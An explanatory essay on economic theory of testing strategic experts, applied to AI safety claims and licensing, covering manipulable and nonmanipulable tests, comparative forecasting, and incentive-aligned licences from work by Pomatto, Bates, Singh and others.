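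An expert may give some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. If he claims a rate of 0.0001, he gains 0.1 in the best case and loses 0.9 in the worst, so he will sign unless he gives the worst case a weight of more than 10 per cent. The tester can deter less pessimistic experts by paying less. With a payment of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.005, a weight of just over 1 per cent is enough to make him refuse. But the lower tolerance extends the deadline for a claimed rate of 0.001 from 2,995 periods to 5,296.

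Paying less does not help against a developer that is sure of a mistaken belief. Suppose a developer is convinced that its new system has an incident rate of 0.001 because the previous one did. It calculates that announcing this rate carries a 5 per cent chance of paying the penalty and an expected gain of 0.05. The contract was designed so that anyone who announces the truth expects a gain, and this developer believes it is announcing the truth. The contract therefore screens out experts who admit to themselves that they have no idea what the probabilities are, but not those who are confidently wrong. This is a serious gap for a safety tester, because an overconfident developer may be at least as dangerous as a bluffer.

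### Waiting without limit

The contract has no closing date. As long as no incident has occurred, the tester can't rule out a later penalty. The expert's claim determines how long she must wait before an incident would count against him. If a period is a day, that wait is more than eight years for a claimed rate of 0.001.

If she announces that she will stop after 10,000 periods, an ignorant expert can claim a rate of 0.0001. His deadline is then 29,956 periods, well after she stops, so he keeps the payment without risk and doesn't need to randomise. This is a simple case of the theorem that no test can discredit a strategic expert within a fixed number of periods if he may announce any theory.

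The lower the rate he claims, the later the deadline, but a claim of exactly zero brings it back to the start. Olszewski and Sandroni describe a similar jump for every nonmanipulable test in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*. As the expert seeks protection for longer periods, some of the random strategies that provide it approach a limiting strategy, which fails to protect him on at least some data.

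### Tests that the ignorant fail on more data

Under the late-incident contract, an ignorant expert risks a penalty only if a long clean run ends in an incident. If the system has an incident in its first week, he avoids the penalty. Theorists have therefore looked for tests that he would fail on a wider range of data. Such a test can form a screening contract, which pays the expert when he announces a theory and penalises him if the test rejects it. If the test wrongly rejects a true theory at most 5 per cent of the time and the penalty is 1, any payment between 0.05 and 0.95 works, provided that every random strategy has at least a 95 per cent chance of rejection on some record.

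Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, constructed the first test that rejects a true theory with probability zero and that no random strategy can manipulate. They begin by passing a forecast only on data as distinctive of it as possible. For example, if a developer claims that each period has a 1 per cent chance of an incident, independently of the others, the share of periods with incidents should settle at 1 per cent in the long run. The tester can reject the claim on every infinite record where it does not.

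The two economists prove that every forecast has a "small" set of records that has probability one if the forecast is true. A set is small, or "category I" in mathematical terms, if countably many nowhere dense sets can cover it. A set of records is nowhere dense if every finite record has some continuation after which the full record cannot be in the set, whatever happens next.

An expert who randomises can sometimes pass even when each forecast passes only on such a set. Dekel and Feinberg therefore use a Lusin set, an uncountable collection of infinite records that shares only countably many members with any category I set. If the actual record belongs to the Lusin set, the expert fails unless his forecast gave that exact record a positive probability. This rule adds no risk for a truthful expert, because the additional records on which he would fail had a total probability of zero. An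 ignorant expert can give positive probability to only countably many records, however he randomises, so he is certain to fail on all the others in the Lusin set.

However, nobody could run the test. To show that a Lusin set exists, Dekel and Feinberg assume the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which the expert says that the results will behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the data then follow a fixed pattern that repeats every three periods. No researcher could work out whether the test rejects him.

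Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge other limits. If no single infinite record has a positive probability, as with a system that has a constant incident rate between zero and one, the records on which they guarantee failure have a total probability of zero. The tester can never declare a pass in finite time, and she can reject a forecast in finite time only if she accepts a small risk of rejecting a true one. Dekel and Feinberg also find it surprising, "perhaps too strong", that their method would let a tester assess a theory from a single data point drawn from a rich enough set of possibilities.

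*A nonmanipulable test* removes the need for the continuum hypothesis. Olszewski and Sandroni generalise the idea of a late incident. In the simple contract, the tester compares the data with one reference record, which has no incidents, and penalises the expert if the data follow it for a long time and then depart from it. Their new test uses an infinite list of reference records, chosen so that every finite record is the beginning of one of them. For example, the list could contain every record with a finite number of incidents.

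In a version of the test that rejects in finite time, the tester could divide a total tolerance of 0.05 among the reference records, with 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second and so on. For each record, she calculates a period long enough that, if the theory is true, the chance of the data following the record for that period and then departing from it is no more than the record's tolerance. She rejects the theory if this happens with any record. Because the tolerances add up to 0.05, a true theory has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejection.

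Suppose the first reference record has no incidents and the second has a single incident, in period 10. For a claimed rate of 0.01, the first deadline becomes 368 clean periods instead of 299. The second rule is odder because, if the first incident comes in period 10, any further incident at any time leads to rejection, even if incidents continue at exactly the claimed rate. This happens because, under the claim, the probability of a first incident in exactly period 10 is only about 0.009, which is already within the tolerance of 0.0125. The rule rarely harms an honest developer, but it has little to do with safety.

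With the complete test, every random strategy is certain to fail on all records outside some category I set. But a category I set can contain all the data that a tester will realistically see. For example, the records with a long-run incident share of 1 per cent form a category I set, and a system with a constant, independent incident rate of 1 per cent produces one of those records with probability one. The same authors extend their result about the data a tester considers likely to any finite list of processes, showing that an ignorant expert can randomise so that he will probably pass, whichever process on the list generates the data. A developer that thinks its system must be one of ten known types could therefore bluff without knowing which type it is.

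A tester who hears forecasts only one period at a time can't run the new test, but she could draw a simpler one at random and keep secret which one she drew. Olszewski and Sandroni show how to draw it so that the chosen test almost certainly has a large set of records on which the expert would fail. But if he knows the odds of her draw, he can randomise his forecasts so that, whatever the record, he is unlikely to fail the test she drew. The records that would expose him differ from test to test, so no single record makes him fail most of them.

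Olszewski and Sandroni are cautious about their test. They do not claim that an ignorant expert would probably fail it, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also do not confidently recommend using it, because it may have undesirable properties that nobody has studied yet.

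## The case for limiting the admissible claims, or adding investigation and rivals

In the basic model, the expert may announce any theory, cannot study the coming results beforehand, and faces no competing claim. A safety tester could instead limit the kinds of claim she accepts, write the contract for developers that investigate before making a claim, or ask a rival to forecast the same results.

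### One failure rate instead of any theory

A bluffer needs the freedom to choose odd theories. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a tester who has her own forecast and passes an expert only if his theory gave the actual record a higher probability than hers did. A bluffer can copy her forecast, rule out one possible record at random and share its probability among the others. Ten pass/fail tests have 1,024 possible records, so he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ruling out the actual one and failing.

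A bluffer can't do this if he has to claim a constant failure rate, with each test independent of the others. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 prompts and rejects the claim if the observed failure rate differs from it by more than 1.5 percentage points. An honest developer fails this test less than 0.3 per cent of the time. A bluffer can name a rate at random, but however he does so, at least one of the ten equal bands between 0 and 100 per cent will contain his claim no more than a tenth of the time. If the true rate lies in the middle of that band, he fails at least about 90 per cent of the time. With a payment of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, his worst case is an expected loss of about 0.4, while an honest developer expects to gain almost 0.5.

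Pomatto works out in general which limits on the admissible theories make such tests possible. An observer who believes that one of the admissible theories is true, but doesn't know which, can give each theory a weight and forecast with the weighted average. A test that ends in finite time can reliably expose bluffers exactly when some choice of weights produces an average far from every admissible theory, meaning that for each theory, the average gives some event a very different probability.

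Theories that each predict a constant failure rate meet this condition. An observer who averages them, giving equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, will put the chance of another failure at two thirds after seeing one. A constant-rate theory never changes its forecast, so the average is not one of these theories. The condition fails if every theory is admissible, because the average is then admissible too.

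If a set of theories meets the condition, the tester can use the imaginary observer as a benchmark. The expert passes if his theory gave the actual record a higher probability than the observer's forecast did. Pomatto proves that, for a given number of tests and a given risk of rejecting a true claim, some test of this type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

Suppose the observer gives equal weight to all constant rates and the tester runs 999 prompts. The observer then considers each number of failures from 0 to 999 equally likely, at 0.1 per cent. A developer that claims a rate of 1 per cent beats this forecast if there are between 2 and 20 failures:

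| True failure rate | Chance that a claim of 1% passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 99.8% |
| 2% | about 56% |
| 3% | about 3% |
| 5% | almost 0 |

Unlike the contract that penalises only late incidents, this test catches a developer that greatly understates its risk. But it often passes one whose true rate is twice what it claims.

Some restrictions are not enough. In another of Pomatto's examples, the expert must give the first result a probability of either less than 25 or more than 75 per cent, but may say what he likes about later ones. A truthful expert who says 76 per cent will still see the opposite result 24 per cent of the time. A tester who wants to reject true theories no more than 5 per cent of the time therefore can't reject him for getting the opposite result, and the later results help her no more than they would without the restriction.

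The same restriction does help if the tester can adjust the payments and doesn't need a reliable verdict. Babaioff and colleagues found that contracts can separate informed experts from uninformed ones exactly when the set of possible theories is not convex, and under this restriction it isn't. For example, the tester could pay the expert 1 if the first result is the one the expert said was more likely, and charge 1.5 otherwise. An informed expert then expects to gain at least 0.375, while one who guesses by tossing a coin expects to lose 0.25.

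A safety claim that fits these restrictions would give one number and the conditions under which it holds. But the system itself must also fit the restrictions. If failures cluster, or users repeat whichever attack worked yesterday, no constant rate describes what will happen. An honest developer would then have no true admissible claim to make, and the tester might reject the developer for reasons unrelated to ignorance.

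### Uncertain rates and later predictions

The tester could allow developers to be unsure of the rate and assume only that the order of the results doesn't matter. In this exchangeable case, an ignorant expert can pass any test of fixed length that true theories are likely to pass. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that such an expert can no longer be sure of passing if the data never end.

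Their test relies on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem shows that every exchangeable theory describes a process in which a failure rate is drawn at random once and every test then fails independently at that rate. The expert claims to know the distribution from which the rate was drawn. Endless data reveal the rate, and the expert's successive forecasts reveal the claimed distribution. The tester can then check the rate against that distribution, using a version of the test that Olszewski and Sandroni built for complete theories.

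The test needs both the restriction to exchangeable theories and endless data. If any theory is admissible, the expert can still bluff even when the data are endless, by Shmaya's theorem on Borel tests. If the theories are exchangeable but the data are finite, the tester can estimate the failure rate as accurately as she likes and still not expose him, because that rate is a single draw from the distribution he claims to know.

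A real tester has only finite data, so it matters whether the developer must name a single rate. Drawing the prompts in random order makes the results exchangeable, but that alone won't stop a bluffer who is allowed to say he is unsure of the rate.

A developer that can't name a rate today may be able to after some experience with the system. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) design a test that requires an expert to submit a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An expert who knows the process passes, and an uninformed expert can't manipulate the test. This works for theories whose parameters can be learned from data, as with the standard processes in statistics, but not if any theory is admissible. A developer could meet this requirement by promising that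 after 30 days of use it will predict the next year's incident rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Stewart, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes a different requirement. His tester has beliefs about which processes are likely, and she accepts that true experts will occasionally fail if she considers this improbable. This makes effective testing possible in general. According to Pomatto, Stewart's test compares the expert's forecasts with those implied by the tester's beliefs. A safety tester would have to write down her own forecast, and the developer would have to beat it. Developers could fail despite making accurate claims if their systems behave in ways the tester thought nearly impossible.

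### Experts whom no evidence can convince

In 1748, the philosopher David Hume questioned whether any amount of evidence can establish a general claim such as "all swans are white". Al-Najjar, Pomatto and Sandroni apply this doubt to the testing of experts in *Claim Validation* (2014). Experts who may remain sceptical of a general claim whatever the evidence can choose forecasts that avoid rejection, but the tester can expose them if they must accept that a claim with enough evidence is probably true.

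The late-incident contract shows how scepticism can protect an expert. The contract works because every ordinary forecast implies a deadline after which a first incident is very unlikely. But suppose an expert says that an incident is certain to happen eventually, yet has no chance of happening by any given date. After a million periods without an incident, he is still certain that the first one lies ahead. The tester therefore can't set a deadline after which a first incident would count against his forecast.

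Ordinary probability theory rules out this forecast because infinitely many zeros do not add up to 1, but the theory of subjective probability that the statistician Leonard Savage developed in the 1950s allows it. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) uses Savage's theory to connect scepticism with a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Blackwell and Dubins showed that, under ordinary probability theory, if two people start with compatible opinions and see the same data, their opinions merge, meaning that they eventually make nearly the same forecasts.

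In Savage's wider framework, opinions may never converge. An example in *Merging and Testing Opinions* can be applied to a system whose chance of an incident halves every period. An optimist is certain that this will continue. A sceptic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the system will one day break down for good, but assigns zero probability to it happening on any particular date. Until a breakdown happens, the data would look the same either way, so the sceptic's estimate stays at 50 per cent however long the system runs.

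Pomatto and colleagues prove that if the expert may announce any opinion of Savage's kind, he can manipulate every test that true experts are likely to pass. A nonmanipulable test exists if he may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible one. In that test, the tester picks one infinite record and calculates how long the data would have to match it before the expert's forecast gives the match a probability below, say, 5 per cent. She rejects him if the data match the record for that long. An expert who picks at random from a finite list of opinions is certain to fail if the data match the record long enough, because each opinion on the list has its own limit.

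This proves that a test exists, but hardly anyone would want to use it. If the chosen record has no incidents, the tester rejects a claimed rate of 1 per cent after 299 periods without an incident. The three economists also show that no test for such opinions can guarantee that ignorant experts fail on all but a "small" set of records, a guarantee that earlier tests gave for ordinary probabilities.

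A safety tester could apply the idea by asking developers to state beforehand what evidence would change their minds. A company that says its system might always fail tomorrow, however long it has run without trouble, would have to say how many trouble-free months would change that view. This requirement removes one way to avoid refutation. But all ordinary statistical forecasts already satisfy the merging condition, and an ignorant expert can use them to pass any test of fixed length. The tester would therefore still need a tighter restriction, such as requiring claims to state a single failure rate.

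### Paying for claims that follow an investigation

In the urn example, the informed expert knows the mixture of colours but nothing about the ball the tester will draw. In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang let him find out more before he makes his claim. Even a contract based on Popper's criterion can then keep ignorant experts away.

Suppose the urn holds red and blue balls. The tester pays 250 to an expert who calls one colour impossible, and charges him 600 if that colour is drawn. An ignorant expert who chooses the colour by coin toss is wrong half the time, so he expects 250 − 300 = −50 and refuses. An informed expert who relied only on knowing that the urn was evenly mixed would also expect −50. But he can pay 50 for a signal that is right about the ball's colour three times in four. If he then calls the other colour impossible, he expects 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. When one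 colour is rare, he may do better by calling it impossible without buying the signal. Every informed expert can therefore expect at least 50.

With a penalty of 600 and this signal, any payment above 200 and below 300 separates the two kinds of expert. If the signal were right only 55 per cent of the time, the tester would need a penalty above 1,000 and a larger payment to match. To set the amounts, she has to know roughly what an investigation costs and how much it reveals.

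Olszewski and Sandroni's result that an expert would rather stay ignorant does not apply here, for two reasons. First, it concerns contracts that only reward the expert and never penalize. Second, their expert can learn at most the probabilities, which may turn out to be 50–50, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang's investigator learns something about the outcome itself.

The example also assumes that the ignorant expert can't buy the signal. If he could, he would expect the same 50 whatever the ball's colour. This need not worry a safety tester, because a developer that has investigated is no longer ignorant. She might worry more that she is paying for claims that can be wrong a quarter of the time.

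Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that screening fails if the ignorant expert has a prior (his own beliefs about the probabilities) that the tester doesn't know. Suppose he is convinced, for no good reason, that 90 per cent of the balls are red. He calls blue impossible and expects 250 − 60 = 190, so he signs without investigating. Anyone who gives one of the colours a probability below about 42 per cent will also sign. The tester can lower this figure by changing the amounts, but never below 25 per cent if evenly informed experts with the same signal are to accept. Like the late-incident contract, this one deters people who admit their ignorance but not those who are confidently wrong.

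A safety claim fits this model only if it concerns something the developer can examine before the tester does. "The system will not give a harmful answer to any prompt in your sealed set" meets this condition because the developer can try similar prompts of its own first. Whether developers can learn enough about their systems this way is a separate question.

### A second forecaster

A tester who rejects an expert still has to decide what to believe. *On comparison of expert* (2017) points out that she will probably turn to another expert or to her own intuition, and so may rely on a model that nobody has tested. She could avoid this by comparing two forecasters from the start.

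Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts is informed. The test compares the probabilities that the two gave to the results that occurred. Suppose one developer says that a system fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a rival says 5 per cent, and the tester sees 2 failures in 200 prompts. That result is about 140 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 per cent as at 5 per cent, so a tester who began with even odds on who was informed would now have odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of the developer.

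If an informed expert's probabilities are correct, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the odds against him in this comparison ever reach 20 to 1, whatever his rival forecasts. The rival can protect himself by making almost the same forecasts as the expert, since the odds will then hardly move, but then the tester loses little by listening to the rival.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tester needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and can reach any desired precision within a fixed time. Neither would be possible with a single expert. The difference comes from the step in the minmax argument that treats a lottery over theories as just another theory. Suppose a separate coin toss has determined whether each of ten systems is perfect or useless. An expert who gives each system a 50 per cent chance of success has described this lottery correctly, and a tester who has only his forecast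 can't fault it. But a rival who knows which systems are perfect will predict all ten results with certainty, so the actual record is 1,024 times as likely under the rival's forecast as under the expert's.

This assumes that one of the two developers is informed. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent, and one developer claims 1 per cent while the other claims 0.1 per cent. The developer that claims 1 per cent will win easily, although it understates the risk tenfold. The comparison shows which forecast was better, but even the better forecast may be inaccurate.

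Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use a test that can reject every expert. Their "cross-calibration" test checks whether each expert is calibrated given the others' forecasts. If one expert forecasts a 10 per cent chance of failure and another 30 per cent on many of the same occasions, at most one of them can be right about the share of failures on those occasions, and if that share is 20 per cent, both are wrong. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do, and false experts fail except on a "small" set of true distributions, in the same technical sense as before.

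Collusion can weaken this test. If two ignorant forecasters agree to announce identical numbers, each faces only the ordinary calibration test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass by randomising. Feinberg and Stewart also describe a similar test that several false experts can't manipulate at the same time, even if no true expert takes part. If all the forecasters are ignorant, such a test can expose them, but the tester still doesn't know how often the system will fail.

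A developer in such a contest would have to state its safety claim as a forecast of particular test results, so that an auditor or competitor could forecast the same results before they arrive. The tester doesn't need to know which forecaster is informed, but at least one should be, and they should not be able to coordinate. An auditor that relies entirely on the developer's own measurements would add little.

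### When nobody sees the alternative

Two forecasters can be judged on the same result, but two people who recommend different decisions often can't. If a developer withholds a system that an auditor wanted to release, nobody finds out what the release would have done. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studies this problem with a decision maker and an adviser, one of whom is better informed. Both care only about winning a contest judged by an observer, who sees the decision, the advice and the outcome of the chosen option. She scores each period and picks the winner by average score.

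Suppose the choice is between withholding a system, which is worth 0, and releasing it, which is worth 1 if the system is beneficial and −1 if it is harmful. If the adviser speaks first, Babichenko has a test that identifies the better-informed side in the long run. A period in which the decision maker withholds the system scores 0. When she releases it, the score is the amount by which the adviser's recommendation turned out worse than the alternative. She wins if the average is above zero, and otherwise the adviser wins. A decision maker who knows exactly which systems are harmful would then do best as follows:

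| Advice | System | Her best choice for the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Harmful | Release | +1 |
| Release | Beneficial | Withhold | 0 |
| Withhold | Harmful | Withhold | 0 |
| Withhold | Beneficial | Release | +1 |

The test rewards her for releasing a harmful system to prove the adviser wrong, and gives her a reason to hold back a beneficial one when he is right. A regulator who used it to find out whether a developer knows more than its auditor could cause the harm she wants to prevent.

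Other scoring formulas share this problem. Babichenko finds a test that identifies the better-informed side when both sides choose at the same time, however many options there are. But he also proves that, with two options, no scoring test that does this can guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision maker could achieve if she weren't trying to win, and a coin toss would secure half. In one example, both sides know that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and under his test the decision maker picks the better option only one time in ten. Comparative tests of forecasts don't have this drawback, since they usually encourage experts to report what they know.

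The order of moves matters too. If the decision maker acts first and the adviser responds, no scoring test can identify which of them is better informed, even in the simple choice between withholding and releasing a system. The adviser may know that a system the decision maker withheld would have been beneficial, but he can't prove it because nobody will observe the outcome. If both options are risky, no scoring test can do this in either order. A tester comparing a developer with a rival is therefore better off asking both to forecast results that she will observe whether or not the system is released, and leaving the release decision out of the comparison.

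## The case for licences that only developers of safe systems would buy

The contracts so far screen developers for knowledge of their systems, so a developer can gain from signing even if its system is unsafe. Under the late-incident contract, a developer that knows its system has an incident in 10 per cent of periods can announce this rate and expect a gain of about 0.05. This suits a tester that wants to reward knowledge, but a safety tester would prefer that no developer with such a system signed.

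This aim is easier to reach in one respect, because the tester no longer needs every informed expert to accept the contract, a requirement on which the minmax argument against verification contracts depends. She can therefore charge an upfront fee and reward only good results.

### When it pays to submit an unsafe system

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a contract of this kind. Its main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. The company knows how good its drug is, but the agency doesn't. The company pays for a trial, and the results determine its licence, which caps how much it may earn from the drug.

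In the simplest version for AI, a developer pays a fee *C* to have its system tested and receives a licence worth *R* only if the system passes. If an unsafe system passes with probability *a*, its developer expects to earn *aR* and pays for the test only if this exceeds *C*. To keep such developers out, the tester has to hold the false-pass rate *a* at or below *C*/*R*.

Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion and the fee is $1 million. The false-pass rate must be at most 0.1 per cent for the developer of an unsafe system to expect no profit. If the tester used the 5 per cent error rate that is common in statistics, that developer could expect $50 million in return for its $1 million. The stricter test need not put off developers of safe systems. A developer whose safe system has an 80 per cent chance of passing still expects a profit of $799 million.

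The right error rate therefore depends on how much money is at stake. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, about 56 per cent of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

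They also examine three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. Dividing that cost by the chance of approving an ineffective drug gives the profit above which a bluff pays:

| Evidence required | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Profit above which a bluff pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
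| One success in two trials | 4.94% | about $1 billion |

The FDA has more discretion than these rules suggest, and estimates of trial costs vary widely. But the comparison shows that a standard that deters bluffing for an ordinary product may not deter it for a very profitable one.

A developer can't get round a well-designed licence by retaking the test, as long as it pays the full fee and faces fresh test data each time. At a false-pass rate of 0.1 per cent, an unsafe system needs 1,000 attempts on average to pass once, and the total fees equal the value of the licence. At a rate of 5 per cent, it needs only 20 attempts on average, which cost $20 million.

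The tester can also offer a menu of licences whose value varies with the strength of the results. Bates and colleagues call the menu incentive-aligned if no licence on it is worth more than *C* on average to the developer of an unsafe system. Random claims protected ignorant experts under other contracts, but choosing a licence at random doesn't help this developer, because an average of amounts no greater than *C* is itself no greater than *C*.

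Dividing such a licence's value by the fee gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the system is unsafe. A high e-value is therefore evidence of safety. Bates and colleagues prove that incentive-aligned menus are exactly the ones that give the best worst-case result for a tester who doesn't know how many developers have unsafe systems. If nearly all of them do, even a small expected profit from buying a licence for an unsafe system would fill the market with unsafe products.

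The tester can let the developer propose a licence and check only that it isn't worth more than the fee to anyone with an unsafe system. If there is only one unsafe type to rule out, a developer that wants to maximise its expected profit will propose an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate of *C*/*R*.

### Which safety requirements a licence can enforce

A regulator can easily keep out unsafe systems if it is willing to keep out safe ones too. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can instead design licences that attract every provider that complies with a requirement and no others. They call this a "perfect market outcome".

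Their answer depends on each system's evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each possible test result. The regulator classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant. Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect market outcome is possible if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. A convex set contains all mixtures of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary.

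Convexity is necessary because expected payoffs are linear:

1. Take two non-compliant systems. To keep both out, every licence on the menu must be worth at most *C* to each of them on average.
2. Now mix their evidence distributions, so that a result comes from the first system with probability *p* and from the second with probability 1 − *p*.
3. The expected value of any licence to the mixture is *p* times its value to the first system plus 1 − *p* times its value to the second. This is also at most *C*.
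4. The developer of the mixture therefore stays out. If the requirement counts the mixture as compliant, no menu can attract it without also attracting one of the two non-compliant systems.

The set has to be closed for a similar reason. If the tester accepts failure rates of up to and including 1 per cent, the licence must be unprofitable at every rate above that. But as the rate falls towards 1 per cent, the licence's expected value approaches its value at exactly 1 per cent, so a developer whose system is at the limit can't make a profit either. The tester can avoid this problem by requiring a rate *below* 1 per cent.

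Singh and colleagues use the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard theorem of geometry, to prove that a closed, convex set is also sufficient. For any compliant distribution, there is a way to score the results so that this distribution has a higher average score than any non-compliant one. The regulator can then rescale the score into a licence. For the requirement of a failure rate below 1 per cent, a single prompt is enough. The tester charges $1 million and grants a licence worth about $1,010,000 if the answer is harmless. The developer of a system that fails on 1 per cent of prompts then breaks even on average, while the developer of one that fails on 0.1 per cent can expect to gain about $9,000.

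That gain is small for a developer that has put $1 million at risk. The theorem guarantees only that compliant developers expect some profit, which might not be enough to persuade a cautious developer to take part.

### Why a checklist can fail

Many safety requirements are checklists. For example, a system might have to give harmless answers both to prompts about weapons and to prompts about self-harm. The non-compliant set then combines the systems that fail the first item with those that fail the second. This combined set usually isn't convex, even if the two sets that make it up are.

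Suppose the tester requires a score above 60 per cent on each of two groups of prompts. She draws one prompt, which is equally likely to come from either group, and sees whether the answer is harmless. A developer has two systems, neither of which complies, and tosses a coin for every prompt to decide which one will answer:

| System | Group A | Group B | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 50% | No |
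| Second | 50% | 90% | No |
| Half-and-half mixture | 70% | 70% | Yes |

Any licence's value to the mixture is the average of its values to the two systems, so a tester who keeps both systems out also keeps out the mixture. She must even turn away an honest developer whose single system scores 70 per cent on both groups, because that system produces the same distribution of evidence as the mixture.

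With such mixing, users in both groups would get a harmless answer 70 per cent of the time, so the mixture meets the requirement as written. Singh and colleagues describe it as a way to get round a regulation without improving the underlying models, which is fair if the regulator objects to the mixture. A tester who still considers the mixture unsafe should write a different requirement.

The tester could also prohibit all mixtures of non-compliant systems, which makes the prohibited set convex. In the example, a non-compliant system can score as high as 100 per cent on one group and 60 on the other, and mixtures of such systems average 80. She would therefore have to demand an average above 80 per cent. Every system that meets this standard scores more than 60 on each group, but the standard excludes a compliant system that scores 75 on both. A longer checklist excludes more compliant systems.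 With ten equally common groups and the same bar of 60, the required average rises to 96 per cent.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a measure such as a weighted average. A requirement that the average exceed 70 per cent would admit the system that scores 75 on both groups, but also one that scores 95 and 50. The theorem also allows a rule that a system must pass at least *one* item on the list, because the systems that fail every item do form a convex set, but few safety testers would want such a rule.

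An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how a regulator might build a convex set by hand. They used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the water birds appear against water, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. One provider trained its model in the ordinary way, and the other used a method that improves performance on the group of pictures the model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land.

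The regulator prohibited the ordinary model and all its mixtures with random guessing. A licence cost 15 and could be worth at most 250. The first 300 pictures were used to set up the comparison. As more results came in, the value of the compliant provider's licence rose to 250, while the other provider never recovered its fee. Almost all the difference came from pictures with an unusual background.

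This test favours the licence, because the regulator built the prohibited set from the same model she wanted to exclude. The experiment doesn't show that the licence would exclude a model that relied on backgrounds differently.

A second experiment dealt with fairness and used a substitute measure. The regulator wanted to limit the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, but she measured how often the predictions differed when she compared one person from each group. If a model makes a positive prediction for 10 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, the gap is 40 percentage points, but the predictions differ in half of all pairs. The substitute never understates the gap, so it keeps out non-compliant providers, but it also deters some compliant ones near the limit.

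### Licences that depend on many results

The proof that convexity is necessary assumes a single draw of evidence, but a real safety test may use thousands of prompts. Singh and colleagues construct licences that depend on many independent results, but only for requirements whose non-compliant set is convex. Their appendix doesn't show that a checklist remains unenforceable when the tester has more data.

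More data can solve the problem. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 independent prompts from each group and grants the licence only if the system scores above 65 per cent on both. A system with a true score of 60 per cent or less on either group passes less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The half-and-half mixture passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With a fee of $1 million and a licence worth $1 billion, the developers of the two original systems stay out and the developer of the mixture enters.

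The linearity argument fails here because the developer tosses a new coin for every prompt. On two prompts from group A, the first system gives two harmless answers 81 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, an average of 53 per cent. The mixture does so only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so the value of a licence for the mixture need not be the average of its values for the two systems.

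The argument still holds if the developer tosses the coin only once and submits whichever system comes up. But then the submitted system is one of the two bad ones, so the tester is right to keep it off the market.

Two independent observations are enough in principle. If a test has finitely many possible results and the non-compliant set is closed, no lottery over non-compliant systems can match a compliant one on both observations. Singh and colleagues' geometric argument then gives a licence for every compliant system, whether or not the non-compliant set is convex. With only two observations, the developer's expected gain could be tiny. In the example with 1,000 prompts per group, a system that scores 61 per cent on both groups would pass too rarely for its developer to recover the fee, so the developer would need a larger test.

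A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. The regulator prohibits three distributions over three possible results, each with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent in a different order. A provider mixes them equally, so each result has a one-third chance. A "naive" regulator, who compares the data with each prohibited distribution separately, grants the provider a licence, but a regulator who also prohibits their mixtures does not.

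With a single observation, the naive regulator's formula would make the licence worth only 95 per cent of the fee, whatever the result. The formula divides the mixture's probability for the result, one third, by the highest probability that any prohibited distribution gives it, which is always 35 per cent. The provider succeeds because many observations reveal that the mixture differs from each prohibited distribution. Singh and colleagues count the provider's success as a failure of the naive regulator, which is right if she considers the mixture unsafe. If she considers it safe, her licence does what the theorem rules out for a single observation.

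The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to checklists than it first appears when the tester has plenty of independent data. She still has to decide whether mixtures of unsafe systems are acceptable and collect enough results on every item.

### What developers know and want

Self-selection works only if developers know whether their systems are safe. Bates and colleagues assume that the agent knows the quality of its product, and Singh and colleagues assume that providers are certain of their evidence distribution. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is safe will still refuse the licence if it judges contracts by the worst case, in which its system is unsafe, but a more optimistic developer will buy it.

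A developer that thinks its system has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe would still buy the licence with a fee of $1 million, a value of $1 billion and a false-pass rate of 0.1 per cent. If safe systems pass 80 per cent of the time, its expected profit is about $8 million. The developer of an unsafe system breaks even on average at this false-pass rate, so any chance that the system is safe makes the expected profit positive.

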